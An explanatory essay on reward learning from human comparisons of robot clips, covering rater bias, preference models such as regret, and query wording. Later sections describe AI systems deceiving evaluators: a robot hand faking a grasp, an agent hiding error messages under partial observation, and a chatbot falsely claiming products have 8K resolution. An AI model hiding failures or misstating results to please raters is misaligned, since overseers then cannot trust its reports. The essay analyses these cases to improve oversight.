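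In the clips, the odds in favour of the slow lift were 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the homes they were 80 to 20, or 4. The odds in the homes were 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 times the odds in the clips, so the engineers multiply the odds for the other objects by 2.67.

| Object | Chose slow in clips | Odds in clips | Odds × 2.67 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glasses | 60% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 80% |
| China plates | 50% | 1.0 | 2.67 | 73% |
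| Plastic cups | 30% | 0.43 | 1.14 | 53% |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this is the same as adding ln 2.67, or 0.98, to the reward gap between the slow lift and the fast one. The correction is easy to build into a reward model.

The correction is also easy to get wrong. Its result looks reasonable for plates, which break like glasses, but suspicious for plastic cups, where it turns a clear preference for fast lifts into a slight preference for slow ones. If households wanted slow lifts because they feared for their glasses, there is no reason to apply the same correction to cups that bounce. A correction measured on one kind of event can only be trusted for events that people care about for similar reasons.

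The sample of 50 households is also small, so the true share that would choose the slow lift could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, which puts the multiplier between about 1.5 and 7. Calibration needs real outcomes, so it is least available for accidents, where a rater's distance from the event probably matters most.

### Does the bias carry over to reward models?

No published experiment seems to have compared a reward model trained on judgements of clips with one trained on choices that had real outcomes. Reddy and colleagues studied hypothetical behaviour, but programs rather than people gave all the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, argue that judgements of clips are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. That is a good reason to look for the problems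 that surveys have, though the size of those problems for clips depends on the task and can still only be inferred.

The question hardly arises for some tasks. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, the clip did not represent a real event, and the rater had as much at stake as any other viewer. The same is true of Atari games.

A person rating a clip of a home robot doesn't have to live with the results, as the robot's owner would. This could bias her ratings in either direction. She may be too tolerant of a fast robot because she doesn't pay for the glasses it breaks, or too tolerant of a slow one because she doesn't have to wait for it after every meal. In a survey about donations, by contrast, people usually overstate how much they would give, because they don't have to hand over the money.

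Bodily presence probably matters most when the robot moves close to people. Holk and colleagues, for example, asked raters to imagine being the people a simulated robot had to avoid, and to consider their comfort. The finding that people keep further from a robot in the room than from one on a screen gives some reason to doubt that imagined comfort matches real comfort, but no reason to doubt a rater who says that a drawer is open.

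The results of the experiments on harm may not apply directly to clips, because participants in those experiments pressed the button themselves. A robot's future owner will mostly watch it work, as the rater does. In this respect, a clip is closer to the real situation than a written dilemma is.

Researchers could test this directly for ordinary household tasks. One group could judge clips of the table robot while another chose how it should behave in their own kitchens for a week, and researchers could then compare the trade-offs that the two reward models learned. They would also have to ask some people the same question twice. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, raters with a plain video interface contradicted themselves on about a fifth of repeated pairs, so the clip and kitchen judgements would disagree somewhat even without hypothetical bias.

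## What do people weigh, and how far does the wording change it?

A *preference model* is the assumed link between a person's unobserved reward function and the choices she states. Researchers usually assume that a rater scores each clip by the total reward in it. But a rater who watches the table robot carry a wine glass may also notice that the glass is about to slip, or that the robot could have taken a safer grip. If the preference model leaves out something she cares about, the algorithm can fit the wrong reward function even when her answers are honest.

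### Three ways to score a clip

The usual score is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards earned within the segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The alternatives also depend on what could happen outside the segment. Write V*(s) for the *value* of a situation s, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. The *change in expected return* adds what the agent can still earn after the segment and subtracts what it could have earned from the start:

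change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

*Regret* measures how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Each step adds to the regret unless the agent took the best available action. Lower regret is better, so regret has a minus sign in the Bradley-Terry rule.

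Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it collects, and gains 50 when it reaches its goal, which ends the run. Each coin disappears once collected. The van starts five moves from the goal, so its best possible score is 50 − 5 = 45.

In clip A, the van makes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. It needs two more moves, so V*(end) is 48. The change in expected return is −3 + 48 − 45 = 0, and the regret is also 0, because no other route would have been better.

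In clip B, the van makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1. It is now eight moves from the goal, so V*(end) is 42. The change in expected return is −1 + 42 − 45 = −4, and the regret is 4.

| What the rater weighs | Clip A: towards the goal | Clip B: away, with two coins | Chance that she picks A | Chance that she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
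| Partial return | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | **0.88** |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | **0.98** | 0.02 |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 | **0.98** | 0.02 |

Suppose a rater picks clip A because the van is going the right way. An algorithm that assumes partial return fits her choice using only the rewards inside the two clips. It may learn a reward function that penalizes coins, because clip B has coins and clip A doesn't.

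Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give another example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits. The other shows a car that escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so a rater who weighed partial return would tend to choose the clip of the car that is about to crash.

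This problem matters more for clips than for chatbots, because a chatbot's answer usually counts as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between preference models mostly disappear in that case.

### Good decisions and good luck

When actions have predictable results, regret is the change in expected return with the sign reversed, as it is for the van. The two differ when the results depend partly on chance.

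Suppose the table robot can place a glass in the rack carefully, which is worth 8, or toss it in. A toss that works is worth 10 because it saves time, and one that breaks the glass is worth −20. The two results are equally likely, so a toss is worth −5 on average. Its regret is 8 − (−5) = 13, whether or not the glass survives. But if nothing happens afterwards, the change in expected return is 10 − 8 = 2 for a lucky toss and −20 − 8 = −28 for an unlucky one.

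A rater who weighs the change in expected return should prefer a robot's lucky toss of a glass to careful placement 88% of the time, while one who weighs regret should almost never prefer it. Neither is unreasonable, but only the second rater's answers show directly that the robot shouldn't toss glasses.

The first rater's answers may not contain that information. If she never makes a mistake, she always ranks the lucky toss first, careful placement second and the broken glass last. She would give the same ranking if a lucky toss were worth 40 instead of 10, even though a toss would then be worth 10 on average and the robot should take the risk. Knox and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons based on partial return can fail to determine the best behaviour, while comparisons based on regret always determine it. Occasional mistakes help the partial return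 model, because the Bradley-Terry rule estimates the size of a difference from how often people get the comparison wrong.

The proof assumes that raters recognise the best available action when they see it. Someone who has never loaded a dishwasher can see that a plate has broken, but may not know that a robot is loading the dishes in a bad order.

### What people chose on a delivery map

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues turned the van example into a game on a 10-by-10 grid. Ordinary roads cost 1 per move and brick roads cost 2. A coin earned 1, a roadblock cost 1, the destination paid 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50 and ended the run. Online workers learned these amounts as sums of money and practised driving the van. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who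 did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the researchers had taught everyone the reward function, they could calculate each path's partial return and regret and check which predicted the answers better. Regret did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Regret typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and partial return gave about 54%.

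The researchers deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which probably made people's choices fit regret less well. They also checked whether people cared about anything besides partial return. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to choose the path that left the van better placed than before.

The choice of model affected the learned rewards mainly when there were few preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better.

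This comparison favored partial return. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it, and without them it produced driving worse than random moves. It needed the extra pairs because comparisons of clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward scale. A reward of +1 per move fits those comparisons as well as −1 does, but with +1 the van earns the most by driving around forever and never reaching its goal. Comparisons in which one path ends early can rule this out. Many researchers instead make every run last the same time, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the end.

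Regret has a practical disadvantage because calculating it requires knowing the best behaviour. A program that assumes people judge by regret must therefore work out the best behaviour again each time it adjusts the reward function. For the van, whose reward had only six components, the researchers approximated the best behaviour using a set of policies prepared in advance. They acknowledge that this could be difficult for more complex tasks, which may be why partial return remains the standard assumption.

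### Learning the wrong thing and getting away with it

If people weigh regret, it is surprising that reward models work so well, because nearly every algorithm assumes that people weigh partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation.

An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for a number for each step, such that the sums over the clips explain people's choices. If those choices follow regret, the numbers that fit best are not rewards. They are the steps' *optimal advantages*:

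A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is the negative of a single step's regret, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. For the van, every move towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A move away has an advantage of −2, because it incurs a penalty of 1 and makes the remaining journey one move longer. If it also picks up a coin, the advantage is −1. Clip B therefore gets −2 − 1 − 1 = −4. The last move into the goal also gets 0, so the learned function does not include the 50 for arriving.

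If the algorithm learns the advantages exactly, using them as rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the van still learns to drive to its goal. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, so the van can earn at most 0 in total, and only by choosing the best action each time. This is equivalent to potential-based shaping, with V* as the fixed value of each situation. It also makes learning easier, because the agent never has to accept a loss now for a gain later. The reinforcement learning is unnecessary, though, because the agent could simply pick the action with the highest advantage.

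Problems arise when the learned advantages contain errors. Suppose the algorithm gives the best action in some situations +0.1 instead of 0. If the van can drive round a loop of such actions, it earns a little on every lap and has no reason to stop, much like the boat in the lagoon. Knox and colleagues found that the harm from such errors depends on the largest total the agent can earn on a loop. Small upward shifts are hard to rule out when the zero point isn't fixed. An agent that picks the action with the highest number in each situation avoids this problem, because adding 0.1 to every action's number doesn't change which is highest.

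The learned function can also be wrong if the map changes, because an advantage describes how good an action is on one particular map. If a road closes and the shortest route now begins with a move that used to lead away from the goal, the function will still penalise that move. The true rewards for moves, coins and arrivals would remain correct, and the van could use them to plan a new route.

### "Better things happen"

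The wording of a query may affect whether people weigh outcomes or decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) showed that wording can change people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it.

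In both versions of that experiment, people had to choose a programme, and only the description changed. With clips, a new wording can also change what the rater has to judge. "Which robot did better?" could refer to the robots' results or to their decisions, so raters who disagree may be judging different things.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by events they could see in it. The instructions for Atari games added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives or had reached a higher level. Contractors were to treat the agent's performance as average if it was already dead when the clip began, but a clip that might show it dying was definitely bad.

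These instructions point towards partial return, though the advice to ignore the past doesn't do so by itself. Regret and the change in expected return also disregard how the agent got into its situation, because both compare its behaviour with what was possible from the start of the clip. Unlike those two measures, partial return also ignores what is likely to happen after the clip ends. A contractor who strictly followed the rule about visible events would have to ignore the wall in front of the speeding car.

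It is unclear whether the contractors did so, because no other group received a different question. One result suggests that they may not have. In Enduro, they rewarded progress towards overtaking, although the instructions only mentioned passing cars and being passed. People who judge how much better placed the agent is at the end of the clip would probably do the same. Rewarding progress also made the task easier to learn, as rewards based on optimal advantage should.

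The researchers' instructions also shaped the reward in more specific ways, settling part of it before anyone saw a clip. For a simulated arm that had to reach a dot, they told contractors that being near the dot for a while and then far from it was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward were minus the distance, an arm that spent half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 would earn the same average reward as one that stayed at distance 1, and the rater should call it a tie. The instruction favours the second arm, as if the reward were minus the square of the distance, which gives averages of −2 for the first arm and −1 for the second.

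### Changing the answers on purpose

Such instructions could be useful if researchers chose them to match the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit a target model instead of changing the model to fit people. They used the delivery game and taught all participants its rewards. Each experiment compared people they tried to influence with a control group. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model, assuming the model always picks the clip with the better score.

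| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (influenced / control) | Matches in the control group | Matches in the influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown beside the clips | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
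| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question only, with random events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first four experiments, regret matched the control group's answers better than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier result. The participants were new, but the researchers and most of the tasks were the same.

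In the first experiment, all three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each path's partial return, another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the control group saw only the paths. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but about three-quarters of their answers agreed with the numbers they saw. In most tests, the rewards learned from their answers also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's.

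This method can't be used in practice, because anyone who can display the true partial return already has the reward function. But it shows how readily people follow a number on the screen, which makes it more likely that the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* followed the reward totals displayed above their clips.

People in the second experiment learned to calculate either partial return or regret. They labelled six practice pairs without guidance, then worked through an example and labelled twelve more pairs with feedback. The researchers also told them how not to choose. For example, they told people learning partial return to ignore whether the van looked likely to do well later.

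Both groups then agreed more often with the model they had learned, but they also answered different questions from the control group. The partial return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far" and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group said which path they preferred. The trained groups were therefore partly solving an arithmetic problem, and they took about twice as long as people without the training.

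Greater agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. Training people to judge by regret improved the reward, but training them to judge by partial return led to poor driving. The likely cause is the familiar problem with the zero point, since too few of the randomly generated paths reached the goal early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included such paths.

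Training people to judge clips by a rule would be more useful if they could apply the rule to other tasks. In the third experiment, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a game with different rewards, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret had no measurable effect on people's answers there.

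Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people who had learned regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. The regret group also felt less able to work out the score. But 2.4 is still fairly easy, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group already agreed with regret in 73% of its answers, which left less room for improvement.

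Answers from people given either kind of training led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's answers did. This is puzzling for regret, because the answers agreed with the model no more than before. With ten people per group, the difference may be due to chance.

**Wording alone.** In the fourth experiment, only the question changed:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
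- The partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- The regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return, while the question about decisions made no significant difference. People in all three groups still gave weight to where the van ended up, though those asked about outcomes did so less. Even so, the rewards learned with either of the new questions led to near-optimal driving more often.

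Even the significant result needs some caution. The statistical tests treated hundreds of answers as separate pieces of evidence, but they came from only nine people per group, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The researchers had also excluded 33 of the 60 people who took part, mostly for not understanding the rules or not paying attention. (In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so those two groups may have differed in more than their training.)

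The fifth experiment added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good idea far from the goal but a bad one close to it, and because the exit was random, a good decision could have a bad result. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" again had no significant effect. The researchers also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to weigh the change in expected return. This question didn't significantly increase agreement with the model based on that change, but it did significantly improve the fit of the regret model.

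One reason may be that "to start with" is ambiguous. It could mean that the van will continue from where the path ends, or that the rater should say which path she likes first. The researchers had chosen the wording carefully, so the result is a good reason to test questions before using them. It is weaker evidence that this question makes people think about regret, because the shift was an unexpected finding among several comparisons.

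### Left, right and order

A rater may also favour a clip because of where it appears. Suppose she prefers the slow lift to the fast one 70% of the time, but on one query in five she clicks the left-hand clip without thinking. She will pick the slow lift 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% of the time if it is always on the left, but 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time if it is always on the right.

Putting each clip on a random side averages these to 66%. The habit then favours neither lift, but it still makes the preference look weaker than it is. The reward gap under the Bradley-Terry rule falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

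Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order of the pairs and of the two paths within each pair. Before fitting the reward, they added a copy of every comparison with the paths and the answer swapped, so that the algorithm couldn't learn anything from position. They did not report whether people favoured one side, so the size of any such bias in their data is unknown. Randomising the order of the pairs stops the same pair from always coming late, when people are tired, but it can't prevent earlier pairs from influencing how a rater judges later ones.

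### Does steering raters manufacture the preference?

One objection to all these methods is that they give researchers the answers they want. If a rater learns that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, her answers may reflect her training more than her preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person uses her reward function to answer, not the function itself. A rater who values both coins and arrivals can report which path earned more, or which was the better decision, without changing how much she values coins or arrivals. An algorithm built for the question she answered can then interpret her answer correctly.

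There is a good case for asking raters about partial return, even though people don't naturally weigh it. A rater can often see whether a plate broke but not whether the robot stacked the plates in the best order. If she reports only the outcome, the robot can work out the strategy, and she is less likely to penalise it for a necessary step that looks like a mistake. But she needs to see clips in which the consequences occur.

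Participants noticed a difference between the rule they had learned and their own opinion. They rated how often they agreed with their rule on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who learned partial return, the rule that the higher score so far is better, gave an average of 4.2, while those who learned regret gave 6.3. The first group was therefore often reporting a score rather than what they thought best. This does no harm if the algorithm treats the answers as reports of a score, but presenting them as people's preferences would be misleading.

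The experiments can't show whether a rater's own underlying reward function stays the same when the wording changes. Everyone in them had learned what a coin, a move and a sheep were worth, so the researchers could check the learned reward against those values. They would have no such values for how much a particular person minds a robot arm passing close to her face. If she has no settled opinion about this, a question about "immediate outcomes" may lead her to decide that only contact matters, while a question about "decision-making" may make her think about what could have gone wrong. In that case, she would have had no reward function for this before she was asked.

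Researchers can rely less on a single wording by asking raters more than one question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers for different preference models, because each set contains information that the other lacks. Comparisons of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparisons of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the table robot, raters could say both that the tossed glass landed safely and that the robot should never have tossed it.

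## What can a clip hide or distort?

Whether a rater judges outcomes or decisions, she can see only what the clip shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the method of Christiano and colleagues, gives an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

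### How a hand learned to fake a grasp

The post describes only the result and the fix, but the way the method works suggests how it probably happened:

1. Early in training, the hand moves more or less at random. In some clips it passes in front of the object, which on a flat screen looks closer to a grasp than waving about at the side.
2. The rater picks those clips. She is answering honestly and doing what she was asked to do.
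3. The reward model learns to give high rewards to positions between the camera and the object. Knowing the hand's exact position doesn't protect it, because it learns from her labels, and those depend on the picture.
4. The agent moves the hand to these positions more often. Some of the new clips look just like a grasp, and the rater prefers them to clumsy attempts at a real one.

Faking a grasp can then bring more reward than grasping, because faking is easier. Suppose an apparent grasp receives a reward of 1 and a visible failure receives 0. If the hand can grasp the object in half of its attempts, trying to grasp brings an average reward of 0.5, while hovering in front of the object brings 1 every time. Trial and error is enough for the agent to learn to hover, even if it has no information about the raters.

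OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side should also work, because it would show the gap between the hand and the object. Many robots already have a second camera. The real robot arm in *Residual Reward Models* had two, though they were used to locate a cube, not to show raters anything. Extra cameras leave fewer blind spots, but an agent can still find one they all share, such as the inside of a cupboard.

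### What the rater believes about the part she can't see

A rater who sees only part of an event has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when an algorithm treats her as if she saw everything. In the paper's model, she forms a belief about what happened and judges each run by the total reward she expects under that belief. The algorithm therefore learns how good a run looks to her, and trains the agent to produce runs that look good to her.

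The *overestimation error* is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse than it is. Averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference, here the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a larger overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the rater.
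- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a smaller underestimation error than the best policy but a lower true reward. It gives up something real to avoid being underrated.

They prove that at least one fault must occur if the same events always produce the same picture and training arrives at a policy that looks best while the truly best policy looks worse. By the equation, if the learned policy has higher apparent reward but lower true reward than the truly best policy, the difference can only come from more overestimation or less underestimation.

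The paper's numerical example uses a text log, but a camera would raise the same problem. An agent has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install a second program, an attempt that succeeds half the time. The agent can also suppress error messages. If the second program doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

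| What happens | True total | What the log shows | Total the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation works | 11 | Success | 11 |
| It fails and the error is visible | −4 | An error | −4 |
| It fails and the error is hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| The agent doesn't try | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. An agent that leaves errors visible earns (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 on average, which the rater estimates correctly. An agent that hides them earns (11 − 5) / 2 = 3, but the rater estimates (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation with an overestimation error of 1.5.

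A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these rewards, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once she believes that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure. But suspicion can also train the agent to make the wrong choice. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she values stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. She values an open attempt at 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so she prefers the attempt. The agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show her that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. In this example, when the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion trains the agent to make the right choice.

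The table robot could have both faults. It might turn a chipped glass so the chip faces away from the camera, or waste time by holding every glass up to the camera before putting it in the rack.

Lang and colleagues also show that a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average even if she saw nothing. Real raters can't keep their knowledge of the agent this accurate, because training changes how it behaves. While faked grasps are rare, a rater may reasonably assume that a hand covering an object is holding it, but training can make faked grasps common.

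An algorithm could try to correct for the rater's beliefs if it were given them. In four tests with a simulated rater, this correction led to the best policy three times, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no correction could infer from the rater's answers which she would prefer. One suggestion in the paper is to combine many low-effort judgements of partial views with a few more laborious ones made with full information. For the table robot, somebody could occasionally walk over and inspect the glasses.

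The stronger evidence that real training produces such behaviour comes from language models. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison et al. and Wen et al., in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. The robot hand shows that this can also happen with clips, but we can't tell from one case how often it does.

### Forces that no camera shows

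More cameras help when an object blocks the view, but some quantities are invisible from every angle. One is *torque*, the turning force a motor applies at a joint. Because evaluators can't see torque in a clip, Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for it from their simulated robot tasks. That made the experiment fairer, but on a real robot large torques still use energy and wear out the gears.

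If raters ignore torque, reward functions that treat it very differently can fit their answers equally well. A reward model that receives the motor commands may even learn to favour high torque, because raters who like quick lifts will tend to choose clips with larger torques.

One remedy is to display sensor readings beside the clip. Most raters don't know whether 40 newtons is a lot, so a bar marked with the force that breaks a wine glass would be more useful than a number. Raters could then decide how much extra force is acceptable to save a second. But a display also directs their attention, and people in the delivery-game experiments readily followed the scores they saw.

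Alternatively, engineers can measure torque with a sensor and subtract a penalty from the learned reward without involving the rater, although somebody still has to decide how large the penalty should be. Adding the penalty after fitting the reward model is safer. In one test, *Residual Reward Models* reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. The robot still learned its task because the correction learned from preferences outweighed the reversed reward. This is useful if the hand-written reward is wrong, but raters who can't see force might overrule a sensible limit on it in the same way.

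### What happens after the clip, and what comes last

Suppose the table robot gently sets down a glass so that part of the glass's base hangs over the table's edge, and the clip ends there. A rater who judges only what she saw will approve of how gently the robot placed it. If she thinks ahead, she has to guess whether the glass will fall.

A longer clip would show the rater whether the glass fell, but judging time grows roughly in proportion to clip length. A 15-second clip should take about ten times as long to judge as the 1.5-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used. Extending only the clips that stop in the middle of an action would add less time. If the recording already includes the next few seconds, the rater can watch them before she judges how the glass was placed, even if the program uses her label only for the original segment.

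Judgements of longer clips depend more on memory, which can also distort them. According to the *peak-end rule*, people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people endured the same minute and then a further half-minute in which the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain overall.

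A rater who remembered a robot's behaviour this way could teach the robot to behave strangely. In the following invented example, a robot works close to a woman who is eating, and the numbers measure her discomfort during each ten-second period.

| Run | Discomfort in each stretch | Total | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 2, 8, 4 | 14 | 6 |

Run B contains everything unpleasant in run A, plus a final stretch of milder discomfort. This lowers B's peak-end average (the mean of the discomfort at the worst moment and at the end), so the rater says B was better. A reward model that adds up rewards over a run can fit this answer only by giving B's final stretch a positive reward, so it would learn that mild discomfort is good.

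Clips of equal length avoid this mistake, but the order of events can still matter. If one clip shows the robot bumping the rack and then setting a glass down gently, and another shows the same events in the opposite order, the total reward is the same and the usual preference model predicts a tie. But a rater who gives extra weight to the last moments will prefer the first clip because it ends well. Events that usually come last, such as letting go of the glass, could then get too much credit or blame.

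Remembering one's own pain is very different from watching a robot on a screen, and viewers have little time to forget the start of a clip that lasts one or two seconds. The effect is a more plausible concern for recordings that last minutes. Asking viewers to draw a reward sketch or mark events while the video plays would make them rely less on memory. For pairwise choices, a program could cut long recordings at random points so that no type of event always comes at the end.

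### Showing the consequences before asking

Sometimes no recording shows the consequences, because it ended too soon or because they would take weeks to appear. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulated them. It tested this on chatbots that give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, so the results are about conversations, not clips.

In the shopping test, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. With ordinary feedback, an evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends. This rewards the chatbot for raising the customer's hopes, and a chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With *hindsight feedback*, the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing a language model's simulation of what the customer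 buys and whether it has the required feature.

The simulation of the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. A false claim may still influence what the customer buys, but it can't make the purchase turn out well. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation contains errors.

A language model supplied the training labels, and 200 people then tried the resulting chatbots. *Utility* in the table is −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If they buy a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable option costs $400 scores 0.8.

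| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so collecting more immediate ratings wouldn't have shown which chatbot was better.

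The same approach might have revealed that the robot hand was not holding the object. If a simulator had continued the clip by raising the arm, the object would have stayed on the table. But the simulator would need the object's true position. A simulator that continued from the last camera image would lack that information, as the rater did, because the hand blocks the view. The clip it generated could then falsely show the object rising with the hand.

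A rater's judgement of a clip can also depend on what the agent does next, which is mostly not a problem with purchases. Suppose the table robot places a glass well, but the simulation continues with the robot's current, clumsy policy, which knocks the glass over ten seconds later. The rater may mark down the good placement because of the later mistake. If the simulation continues with a very skilful policy instead, that policy may rescue a glass that today's robot would have dropped. Whoever builds the simulation has to choose which policy to use, and the choice affects which behaviour the labels favour.

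### When the higher-scoring clip looks worse

Raters who are given more information still have to decide what matters in a clip. In the window-opening experiment in *Residual Reward Models*, most volunteers sometimes preferred the lower-scoring clip, even though they could see both scores. The researchers' explanation is that a segment can score well but look clumsy or indirect. This is an interpretation, since they don't report how many comparisons went this way or what reasons the volunteers gave. Still, the choices suggest that the volunteers didn't simply follow the scores.

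The benchmark scores this task by how close the window is to its open position and how close the hand is to the handle. A jerky or roundabout movement does not in itself lower the score. Whether the volunteers made a mistake depends on why they disliked such movement.

A volunteer may have predicted that the clumsy arm was less likely to get the window open. If clumsy arms open windows just as reliably, she was wrong, and seeing a longer clip or the outcome should change her answer.

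She may instead have expected both windows to open and still disliked how one arm lurched at the handle. More information wouldn't change her mind, and the score can't prove her wrong, because its designers left out something she cares about.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by showing the rater that both windows open equally fast and without damage, then asking again. If she still chooses the smooth movement, they can reasonably treat that as a preference, though she may not be the right person to ask. Somebody who shares a kitchen with the robot may care a lot about lurching, while the owner of an unstaffed warehouse may only want the job done.

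Short clips can also make a rater seem to care more about appearance than she does. When a robot arm is learning to open a window, every clip shows how smoothly the arm moves, but only a few show the window opening. If neither clip in a pair shows the result, she may have to judge by smoothness alone, so a reward model trained mostly on such pairs could give smoothness more weight than she would. More clips that show how the task ends would let her choose between a smooth attempt that fails and a clumsy one that succeeds.

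### Correct answers that teach the wrong feature

A reward model can go wrong even if the rater sees everything that matters and answers correctly. *Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on the game can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. These agents learned from the game's rewards, not from human preferences, but reward models can make the same kind of mistake.

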